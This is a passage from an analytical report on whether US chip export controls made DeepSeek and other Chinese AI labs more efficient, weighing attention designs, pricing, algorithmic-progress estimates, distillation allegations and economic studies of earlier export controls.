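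The price of cached input reflects DeepSeek's engineering more closely. V4 keeps compressed cache entries on disk, so when a request begins with text the model has already processed, it can reload most of the results instead of recalculating them. This matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a long task and rereads the same files and instructions at every step. Franzen describes an agent that reuses 500,000 tokens 100 times. Reading those tokens from the cache would cost $0.15 with V4.1-Flash, compared with $20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 with Claude Opus 5.

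V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, uses 8 billion parameters to read each input token and 16 billion to write each output token. DeepSeek (2026) says that the model's KV cache is smaller than the previous generation's. The off-peak price of cached input is 57% lower than V4-Flash's, while the price of output is only 9% lower, as one would expect if the main saving was in the cache.

### Whether chip limits explain these designs

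The best argument that the restrictions made DeepSeek more efficient concerns the number of chips. Every chip used to answer users is unavailable for research, and Azhar and Petrovic suggest that perhaps half of China's AI compute goes to inference. A design that fits eight times as many conversations on a chip partly substitutes for buying more chips.

DeepSeek's pricing also suggests that capacity was tight in 2026. The company charges double at peak times, which DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares to electricity markets. The peak periods are weekdays from 9 to 12 and from 14 to 18 Beijing time, when Chinese offices are busy. A company with plenty of spare chips would have less reason to steer customers towards off-peak hours. The overall price increase is weaker evidence, since DeepSeek had taken on outside investors and was planning a stock-market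 listing, which could also explain the increase.

Latent attention suits the H20 poorly. The H20 combines slow arithmetic with fast memory, so a lab that relied on it should try to save arithmetic. Latent attention uses more arithmetic, because all of V3's 128 query heads have to work on the whole compressed vector. This takes about 242 operations for each byte of cache the chip reads. In the time it takes to read a byte, the H800 and H100 can each do about 295 operations, which closely matches what the design needs, but the H20 can do only 37.

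At its maximum 16-bit speed, an H20 would need about 1.9 nanoseconds per earlier token to compute one layer of latent attention, but only about 1.0 nanoseconds to read the larger cache of a Llama layer. Latent attention would probably be slower on an H20, though it would still save memory.

V3.2's sparse attention saves arithmetic, so it would help on an H20. But DeepSeek measured V3.2's costs on its actual service, which ran on H800s, and it also served V3 and R1 on H800s, according to its 2025 account. Although DeepSeek may have used H20s elsewhere, these figures give no reason to think that it designed its models around that chip.

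The influence of Huawei's chips is clearer in V4. DeepSeek developed software that divides the experts into small groups, so that a chip can calculate with one group while data for the next is arriving. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with good conventional software. The method also tolerates slower connections between chips, and V4 no longer needs V3's rule limiting each token to experts on four servers. But the method saves time on both companies' hardware, and DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version.

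Unusual designs also make it harder to switch chips. V4 initially ran poorly on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers improved V4's performance more than a hundredfold in the first 26 days. A lab that mainly wanted its model to run easily on non-Nvidia chips might have chosen a more conventional form of attention.

The origin of latent attention is another reason to doubt that scarcity drove its invention. By Liang's account, the young researcher who proposed it had reviewed how attention designs were evolving and wanted to try an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months making it work. Liang also said that anyone at the company could use its training chips without approval. That freedom is hard to reconcile with scarcity as the motive, although a company with little memory to spare might have been more willing to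 fund months of development.

The V3.2 and V4 reports give the growing length of the texts models have to handle as the main reason for the later designs. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and agents may work with whole collections of documents. More efficient attention also helps with training, because a model writes many long answers during reinforcement learning. Labs with unrestricted chips face the same computing demands. Zhao and colleagues say that models' memory needs grow more than tenfold a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50% a year.

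### How unrestricted labs cut the same costs

In 2019, three years before the chip restrictions, Google researchers proposed sharing one set of keys and values among all the heads in a layer. In 2023, other Google researchers introduced the compromise that Llama uses, in which each group of heads shares one set. Zhao and colleagues list other methods that DeepSeek did not invent, such as keeping only recent tokens and storing the cache in numbers with fewer bits. They also credit earlier work for multi-token prediction, which V3 uses to draft extra tokens with little computation and check them in parallel. V4 borrows two smaller techniques from work that OpenAI published in 2025.

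Latent attention was still an advance on sharing. Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group adopted it, which suggests it was useful beyond DeepSeek. Whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google developed something equally good is unknown.

Their prices offer only a rough clue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot all charge a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, while V4.1-Flash charges a fiftieth. The larger discount may reflect DeepSeek's unusually small cache, but it could also be a commercial decision to attract people who run agents. For other uses, American companies compete at similar prices. Franzen lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 for new input and $1.20 for output, and one version of Meta's Muse Spark at $0.10 and $0.20. V4.1-Flash costs $0.30 and $1.20 at peak times.

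Moonshot faces the same chip restrictions as DeepSeek and used latent attention in an earlier model. Yet its Kimi K3 costs exactly three quarters as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for cached input, new input and output, and several times as much as any model DeepSeek sells.

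## Measurement: whether DeepSeek and other Chinese labs beat the efficiency trend

To tell whether DeepSeek beat the general trend in efficiency, we have to compare the compute V3 needed with what a typical lab would have needed for an equally capable model at the same date. Prices can't show this. V3 was several times ahead of the trend when measured against Meta's Llama, but somewhere between on trend and about three times ahead when measured against the best American models. For Chinese labs as a group, the best-known figure is Azhar and Petrovic's estimate of four to seven times, but it compares the labs with an old scaling law rather than with their American rivals.

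### How researchers measure the trend

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate algorithmic progress. The simpler is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. Both require knowing each model's training compute, which companies often keep secret, so the estimates vary enormously.

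The usual historical baseline is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and scores each one on how well it predicts text. Prediction error falls as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training data (D). The paper assumes that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data:

error = A ÷ (aN)^α + B ÷ (dD)^β

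Here A, B, α and β are constants, while a and d grow by a fixed percentage each year. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a × d is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the error of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, falling by a factor of 2.7 each year. The uncertainty range is roughly 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall by a factor of 5.3 to 1.8.

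That estimate stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score per model. They used families of Llama models, which Meta had trained with the same methods at different sizes, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. They attributed the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but one of the three Llama families implies a fourfold fall and another a twentyfold fall.

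*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the American AI safety institute MIRI, gives a much higher figure. It tracks the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach each capability level. This measure is the closest to DeepSeek's situation, because a lab that is catching up can copy methods and learn from its rivals' models. But Epoch AI warns that trends fitted to a handful of models are very noisy, and that labs may train their models to do well on the tests.

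*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is a useful check because it excludes Chinese models from the trend. It uses measurements by METR, an organization that tests how long a task AI models can complete, and estimates the trend at about 3.5-fold a year.

The trend may also depend on how much compute a lab has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer with an older network design, the LSTM, in small training experiments. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a yearly gain of about 2.2-fold, most of it from two innovations that work better at larger scales. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, but if it is right, a lab whose compute barely grows should fall behind the field's trend, so merely keeping up would be an achievement.

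| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7-fold | Text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | Length of tasks that non-Chinese models complete |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | Scores on 38 tests |
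| Epoch AI | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | Author's judgement, covering all stages of training |
| MIRI | About 60-fold | Cheapest models at each capability level |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) found that efficiency estimates based on the cost of running models are close to the 2024 baseline once they are adjusted for cheaper hardware. It also cautions that the inference study it used covered only two tests and a small group of open models.

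Some of these methods assume that all labs are equally good at any given time, which is especially awkward here because a test of DeepSeek's efficiency looks for differences between labs. Epoch AI's essay acknowledges that an earlier paper by the same author made this assumption, and cites a critic who thinks the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated as a result.

### V3 against Llama

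A fair test needs an earlier model with similar capability and known training compute. Llama 3.1 405B is the obvious choice, because Meta released it in July 2024, five months before DeepSeek-V3, and V3 outperformed it in DeepSeek's tests. Llama took 11.5 times as much compute to train as V3.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a lab should need r^(5/12) times less compute after five months. The table compares that reduction with the one DeepSeek achieved.

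| Yearly improvement | Expected saving over five months | V3's saving beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 1.5-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 4-fold | 1.8-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.1-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 60-fold | 5.5-fold | 2.1-fold |

V3 is more efficient than the trend predicts at every rate of improvement considered. This is the best evidence that DeepSeek beat the trend, and it holds despite uncertainty about how fast the trend is.

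Llama is a weak baseline for this comparison. Meta used a dense design when others had moved to mixtures of experts, and Liang considered Llama's architecture two generations behind the best. DeepSeek's wide margin over Llama may therefore be due as much to Meta's design choices as to DeepSeek's efficiency.

Labs with unrestricted chips also differ this much in efficiency. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and trained it with about a fifth of the compute for similar performance. This gap is most sensibly read as one lab being several times more efficient than the other, because treating it as a month of general progress would imply a yearly improvement of 5¹², or about 240 million times. Export controls did not cause the gap, which is about as large as V3's lead over Llama after removing the trend.

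### V3 against the best American models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would make better comparisons, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their training compute. Amodei gives a rough cost for Sonnet, "a few $10M's", and says Anthropic trained it without using a larger model. He describes V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.

His fourfold yearly improvement is in cost, so it apparently includes better hardware as well as better algorithms. RAND's figures give the same rate. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months and hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, the cost of that capability falls fourfold a year.

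Over 7 to 10 months, that rate would make a model 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper. If "a few" means two to four, Sonnet cost $20 million to $40 million, or 3.6 to 7.2 times DeepSeek's figure for V3. On those numbers, V3 was somewhere between slightly cheaper and about three times cheaper than expected from the trend.

Amodei nevertheless concluded that V3 was on trend at best, because he allowed a factor of two for V3 being the weaker model. That raises the expected saving to between 4.5-fold and 6.3-fold, which roughly matches the actual saving.

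So his conclusion depends heavily on the twofold allowance, and he doesn't show how he arrived at that figure. He says Sonnet remained much better at real-world programming and did better on many of Anthropic's internal tests. That is relevant, but he runs the company that makes Sonnet. CSIS considered DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, which suggests a smaller allowance. If the trend is closer to Epoch AI's tenfold a year, though, V3 was on trend even without an allowance, since the expected saving over the same months would be 3.8-fold to 6.8-fold.

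This evidence is too imprecise to show whether DeepSeek was on trend or three times ahead of it, but it does rule out the popular impression that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei predicted that several companies would soon produce models of V3's quality very cheaply, which would be surprising if labs could learn how only under a chip shortage.

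### Efficient models from unrestricted labs

OpenAI had already released a small, cheap model, GPT-4o mini, in July 2024. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, it scores 1.66, compared with 1.60 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and 1.67 for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model a few months earlier. Epoch AI says that gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, used about as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, but did far better on a broad test of knowledge. That implies that training efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year at OpenAI, which was free to buy any chip.

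Google sells a line of cheaper models, Flash, alongside its larger Gemini models. Mistral, which could also buy chips freely, released Mixtral a year before DeepSeek's V3. These companies wanted efficient models because such models are cheaper to run and faster for users.

A small model's overall score can overstate how well it performs in a particular use. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did worse on a test of real software problems than its results on other tests would suggest. Amodei made a similar complaint about DeepSeek's V3.

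These examples also aren't equivalent to V3. V3 was DeepSeek's largest model, while companies often train small models on the outputs of their own larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. A small model made this way is cheap partly because the company has already paid for the large one. The American record thus shows that labs pursue efficiency without a chip shortage, but not how cheaply they could have trained V3 from scratch.

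### Where "four to seven times" comes from

Azhar and Petrovic's essay, titled *Inside the Chinese AI labs where America's AI controls created its toughest competition* in English, claims more broadly that Chinese labs as a group are unusually efficient. According to Huxiu's translation, the United States had about three times as much deployable AI compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. Azhar and Petrovic assume that about half of China's compute serves users, which would leave Chinese labs at the end of 2025 with roughly as much for training as American labs had in mid-2023.

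Azhar and Petrovic then apply the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula for how performance improves with model size and data. They estimate that Chinese models are six to eight months behind, whereas the law implies a lag of at least two years. They convert the difference into efficiency and conclude that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much from each unit of compute as the law predicts.

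This is a residual, the part of the result that remains after accounting for measured compute. Anything else that helps the models, or makes them look better, ends up in it:

residual = better methods × help from distillation × uncounted compute × inflated test scores

Even the part due to better methods is mostly not specific to China, because any lab that kept up with the 2024 baseline for two years would beat the scaling law by a factor of 7.3.

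To find out whether Chinese labs are more efficient than American ones, we have to compare them directly. As we did for Liang's figures, we divide the compute gap by the growth in effective compute at the American frontier during the lag. At CSIS's growth rate of 13.8-fold a year, this gives the following efficiency relative to the American leaders.

| Lag | With a fifth of the compute | With an eighth | With a twentieth |
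|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 10.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 5.4 times |
| 8 months | 0.9 times | 1.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 12 months | 0.4 times | 0.6 times | 1.4 times |

Azhar and Petrovic's own inputs, an eighth of the compute and a lag of six to eight months, imply that Chinese labs are 1.4 to 2.2 times as efficient as the American leaders. That would be a real advantage, but much smaller than four to seven times.

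Estimates of the lag vary too much to support even that with confidence. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months. DeepSeek estimated three to six months, according to Azhar and Petrovic, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated eight. In congressional testimony in April 2026, Kyle Chan said only "several months or more". A month later, Liang told investors it was one to two years. The shortest of these lags would imply impressive efficiency, while Liang's would imply little or none.

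Training models specifically for benchmarks can make the lag look shorter than it is. Azhar and Petrovic acknowledge that companies can game benchmarks and that scores may not reflect how well a model works in practice. If the true lag were 12 months instead of six, the implied efficiency would fall by a factor of 3.7. No one has shown that Chinese labs train for benchmarks more than American labs do, so this possibility only makes the efficiency estimate less certain.

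The compute figures are also uncertain. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that China processes 9,000 trillion tokens a month, but the translators point out that the official figure for March 2026 was 140 trillion a day, less than half as much. If inference takes a quarter of China's compute instead of half, labs have 1.5 times as much for training, and the range of four to seven falls to between 2.7 and 4.7. The compute estimate includes data centres in Malaysia and Singapore but may miss smuggled chips. Any missing compute would reduce the residual further.

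The compute ratio between two labs can also differ from the national ratio. Five companies hold most American training compute, while China's is spread over many more, so a leading Chinese lab may have well under an eighth of its American rival's compute. That would make the Chinese lab look more efficient. But Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese industry. If so, a Chinese lab with a fifth of its country's compute would have about a fifth of OpenAI's, which is more than an eighth.

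Some of the efficiency is surely real. Azhar and Petrovic report that several labs adopt a new method only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. Eight to eleven such changes would compound to a four- to sevenfold gain, and Chinese labs can take many of them from one another's papers. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* also treats the labs' efficiency breakthroughs as genuine, but notes that the labs wanted to impress influential visitors. Understanding AI's reporter travelled in the same group as Azhar and Petrovic, but the main lesson he or she drew was that compute shortages are holding Chinese AI back.

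### Distillation

Distillation is the most contentious part of the residual, because the compute behind the stronger model doesn't appear in the lab's own training figures.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. In a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, it accused DeepSeek of continuing the practice. Anthropic was more specific that month, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of these, around 1%, to DeepSeek. On these figures DeepSeek was far from the heaviest user, although a small set of well-chosen examples can teach a model a lot.

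DeepSeek has denied part of this. Guo and colleagues wrote in the expanded version of their R1 paper that they had not deliberately used text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of V3's pretraining. They acknowledged that V3 might have learned indirectly from answers from OpenAI's models in its web data. They also told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. These statements don't address the accusations about later models.

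Amodei's calculation does not account for distillation. He takes no position on the reports of it and accepts DeepSeek's description of its training. If V3 did benefit from American models, DeepSeek's own methods were less efficient than his calculation suggests.

It is unclear how much distillation distorts the general trend. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate because the compute spent on the larger models they learned from would otherwise go uncounted. Including them lowered the estimated yearly improvement from sixfold to about fivefold. That suggests the trend doesn't depend on distillation, though companies often don't disclose when they use it.

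More direct evidence came in November 2026, when American companies' safeguards against distillation seemed to be working. Zhipu missed its planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter said the increasingly effective safeguards were partly to blame. Moonshot has also reportedly begun distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

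Two anonymous sources reported the delay, but only one of them blamed the safeguards, and models often run late for ordinary reasons. GLM-5.5 is also very large, at about 3 trillion parameters, so a lack of compute may have contributed. Still, the two reports together suggest that leading Chinese labs depended on American models enough that losing access mattered. In *Eight Days in China*, White assumes that Chinese models benefit from distillation, and argues that restricting it would hurt American developers at least as much as Chinese labs because American companies are adopting those models.

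On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If this is true, Zhipu achieved the kind of efficiency gain Azhar and Petrovic describe, at a time when American models were becoming harder to access.

Distillation also complicates the argument that the restrictions backfired. A lab short of chips has a strong reason to learn from a rival's model instead of repeating the rival's experiments, so distillation may be one of the clearest responses to scarcity. But distillation also makes the lab more dependent on American compute, and American companies can make it harder.

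### Differences among Chinese labs

All Chinese labs face the same export controls. If the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's efficiency, we would expect other Chinese labs to have made similar advances at about the same time.

In mid-2024, Chinese labs showed little sign of beating the efficiency trend. Most Chinese companies were copying Llama's architecture, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that the best Chinese models needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. Alibaba's dense Qwen model was more economical than Llama, but mainly because it was smaller.

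In the two years after that, the other labs caught up partly by adopting DeepSeek's methods. Besides the labs that took up latent attention, Azhar and Petrovic mention Xiaomi, whose MiMo-V2-Pro uses two efficiency techniques that DeepSeek had published in 2024. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. That was more than three and a half years after the first controls. But a ranking measures capability, and a highly efficient lab could still rank low if it had very little compute.

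The shortage was less severe at ByteDance and Alibaba, which had far more money and chips than the startups. Chan attributes the startups' lack of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. But not every startup short of money and chips produced a model like V3, so the controls can't explain why DeepSeek was the one to develop its methods, though they may help explain why so many Chinese labs were eager to use them.

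## Studies of innovation under compute limits and export controls

A chip shortage can make a lab more inventive only if the lab still has enough compute to develop new methods. A few researchers have estimated how much compute that requires. Economists have separately studied how Chinese companies responded to earlier US export controls. Those studies address causation more directly but have less to do with AI.

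### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the operations in the training runs that the original paper describes and noted the combined speed of the chips. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed hardly any operations because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could test without training a whole model. But some of these nine need many chips at once. Testing one method of dividing a model among chips took hardware as fast as nearly 500 H100s.

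Barnett then worked out which innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. A cap at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware.

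This count gives every innovation the same weight, but the half that the GPT-2 cap would have ruled out includes the Chinchilla scaling law, an important method for 8-bit training and most of what DeepSeek itself contributed to V3. The table gives Barnett's figures for DeepSeek's five innovations and shows how long the experiments would take at the speed DeepSeek's engineers measured when training V3.

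| DeepSeek innovation | Operations | On 8 H800s | On V3's 2,048 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| More and smaller experts | 1.2 × 10²³ | 15 months | 1.7 days |
| Multi-head latent attention | 1.6 × 10²³ | 19 months | 2.3 days |
| Tests of training models to fill gaps in text | 8.6 × 10²² | 11 months | 1.3 days |
| New way of balancing the experts' load | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 10 days | 1 hour |
| DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction | 1.7 × 10²³ | 21 months | 2.6 days |
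| All five | 5.4 × 10²³ | 5.5 years | 8 days |

A lab with eight of these chips would have needed more than five years to do what DeepSeek's V3 cluster could do in eight days, so Barnett's caps are far stricter than anything DeepSeek faced. Caps that strict would have blocked most of DeepSeek's best work, but the actual shortage left plenty of room for it. The eight-chip result also excludes all five of these innovations, because Barnett had no hardware figures for them or for eight others.

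Published experiments account for only part of the compute used in research. Barnett did not count failed ideas, early trials or later tests at larger scale, so he calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. If DeepSeek used ten times as much compute as it reported, its cluster would have needed 79 days, longer than the 54 days that V3's pretraining took. But researchers with fewer chips could have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones earlier, so the figures are not the minimum compute that these inventions required.

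Innovations are also becoming more expensive to develop. Among those that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold, while computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. A company with 20,000 such chips, roughly what Liang said DeepSeek had in May 2026, could still run an experiment of that size in under two days, but it couldn't try as many ideas as a richer rival.

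Barnett's data provide little evidence about whether scarcity motivates researchers, and he notes that his analysis does not model the idea that "scarcity breeds creativity". Six of the 36 innovations came from China. Five were DeepSeek's, and the sixth was rotary position embedding, which dates from 2021, before the controls. Barnett warns that China's share is probably too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

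### Advances that depend on scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help models of any size, from compute-dependent ones, which help only large models. It measures both by "compute-equivalent gain", the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new one needs. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much.

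Sanderson and colleagues tested five methods on two small language models. They expected the benefits of sparse attention and multi-query attention (Google's 2019 method of sharing keys and values) to depend on scale. They expected the other three to help at any size: FlashAttention, which organizes the attention calculation to suit a chip's memory; layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range; and rotary position embedding, which encodes how far apart tokens are.

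| Method | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods did improve with size, but the supposedly scale-independent ones together made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient and the larger one only 1.8 times. Two sizes are too few to show where either trend leads, and both models are thousands of times smaller than V3. Sanderson and colleagues also stopped training after 50,000 steps, when the larger model would have needed about 600,000 to finish. The gain reported for the larger model with sparse attention looks inconsistent, because that model ended with a lower prediction error than the unmodified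 one (3.418 against 3.542) and so should have had a gain above 1.

Most of DeepSeek's best-known methods belong to the compute-dependent group. Sanderson and colleagues could not test mixture of experts, but they put it in this group because its largest benefits appear in models that take more than 10²³ operations to train. They estimate the gain at 7- to 11-fold, but the upper figure comes from comparing V3 with Llama, and the two models differ in many other ways. Sparse attention, which DeepSeek adopted in V3.2, is in the same group. They do not classify latent attention, but it serves the same purpose as multi-query attention. V3 also uses rotary position embedding, which is in the other group.

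DeepSeek trained V3 with more than 30 times the compute at which mixture of experts is supposed to help most. It had few chips compared with its American rivals, but enough to benefit from methods that need scale. So its success is poor evidence of what a lab with very little compute could do.

### Why scale-dependent methods favour the lab with more chips

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes a stronger case that scale matters. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The later study tried to account for that gain by removing newer components from a small Transformer and retraining it. All the changes tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, together improved efficiency less than tenfold at small scale. Adding published estimates for other methods brought the total to under a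 hundredfold.

Much of the missing gain appeared in experiments that compared how the designs improve with more compute. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, the paper attributes a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a 3.7-fold gain to balancing model size and data better under the Chinchilla law. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that it can reconstruct.

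Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of progress and found it negligible. But the later models in their data were usually also larger, so the effect of newer methods was hard to separate from that of scale. The newer paper is based on controlled experiments, but on models of at most 29 million parameters, and it acknowledges that its large-scale figures depend heavily on how steeply LSTMs improve.

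An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in two simple equations. Let C be capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is

C = A × T,

so better algorithms help every lab in the same proportion. In the extreme case of dependence on scale,

C = min(A, T) × T,

and better algorithms are useless to a lab without the compute to exploit them. Suppose one lab has 5 units of compute, another has 100, and A rises from 5 to 50. Under the first equation, both labs become ten times as capable. Under the second, the larger lab still gains tenfold, but the smaller one stays exactly where it was.

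Real methods lie in between. If a new method doubles efficiency for a small lab and triples it for a rival with 20 times the compute, the rival's lead in effective compute grows from 20-fold to 30-fold. A small lab that publishes such a method helps its rival more than itself. The small lab may also fail to find the method, since it can look unimpressive in a small experiment. Sanderson and colleagues point out that larger labs have an advantage even with methods that work at any scale, because they can test more of them.

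It is less clear whether this affects competition between the US and China today. Labs in both countries already use Transformers, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most improvements to the Transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size it tested. Contrary to Sanderson and colleagues' view, it also treats mixture of experts as a twofold gain regardless of scale. If that is right, both small and large labs can get DeepSeek's most important saving. Scale would matter most if there were another change as large as the Transformer.

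Another reading of this history is more favorable to the backfire argument. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected more compute. Researchers who expected little might have looked for different methods, as the theory of induced innovation would predict. Because the leading labs' compute grew throughout the period, the record cannot show what a long shortage would have produced.

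### The thirty semiconductor companies

Studies of companies can compare firms affected by the controls with unaffected ones. One such study has a misleading reputation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article arguing that technological leads in AI don't last, describes how Chinese firms responded to chip controls by stockpiling and innovating. It then cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that affected companies increased their research spending and patent filings, and suggests that the controls strengthened them. A reader would naturally assume that these companies were Chinese.

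CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the companies in an American stock index, all based in the United States or allied countries. These are the sellers whose exports the US government restricted, so the study is about whether losing Chinese customers hurt innovation outside China.

The CSIS study used what managers told investors to classify companies as affected or unaffected. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls spent 68% more on research in the following two years than in the two years before, compared with 27% more for the others. CSIS had no patent results for that period because patent offices take 18 months to publish applications. The patent increase that Abiri mentions followed the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, when filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the rest. The study attributes the 2022 result to the AI boom, since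 the controls covered AI chips and the affected companies were therefore selling into a booming market.

### Chinese companies under earlier controls

The best causal evidence that export controls stimulate innovation comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them before it took effect. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped categories.

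The affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the US fell by about 90% relative to the comparison group, and purchases elsewhere did not make up for the loss. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies. These increases are roughly what the backfire argument predicts. Despite this innovation, the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% over the period.

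In one of several checks, Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one. The rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Matching cannot rule out that Chinese government support contributed to the results, because officials chose which goods to drop mainly by their military importance, and the Chinese government had its own reasons to support domestic versions of the important ones. The earliest records of who sold to whom date from 2014, so some of the supplier relationships may be a result of the controls.

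The lesson may not apply to AI chips. A manufacturer that loses an imported component can still use its laboratories to develop a replacement. An AI lab does its research on chips, so losing them reduces its ability to do research as well as its output.

Later studies examine the Entity List, which names organizations that need a US licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 Chinese firms on the list with similar firms that were not on it, using patents filed from 2006 to 2021. The sanctioned firms' patents fell in both number and quality. The decline in patenting came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that losing collaborators mattered more than losing goods. Patenting rose modestly among firms in fields that supplied technology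 to the sanctioned firms, and fell among firms in fields that used the sanctioned firms' technology.

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) found a similar pattern, in which sanctioned firms and their customers suffered while firms further up the supply chain became more productive and filed more original patents. A Columbia Business School brief, probably on the same research, reports that decoupling led to more patents in both countries but made Chinese companies less efficient and less valuable. It attributes this decline to "reinventing the wheel".

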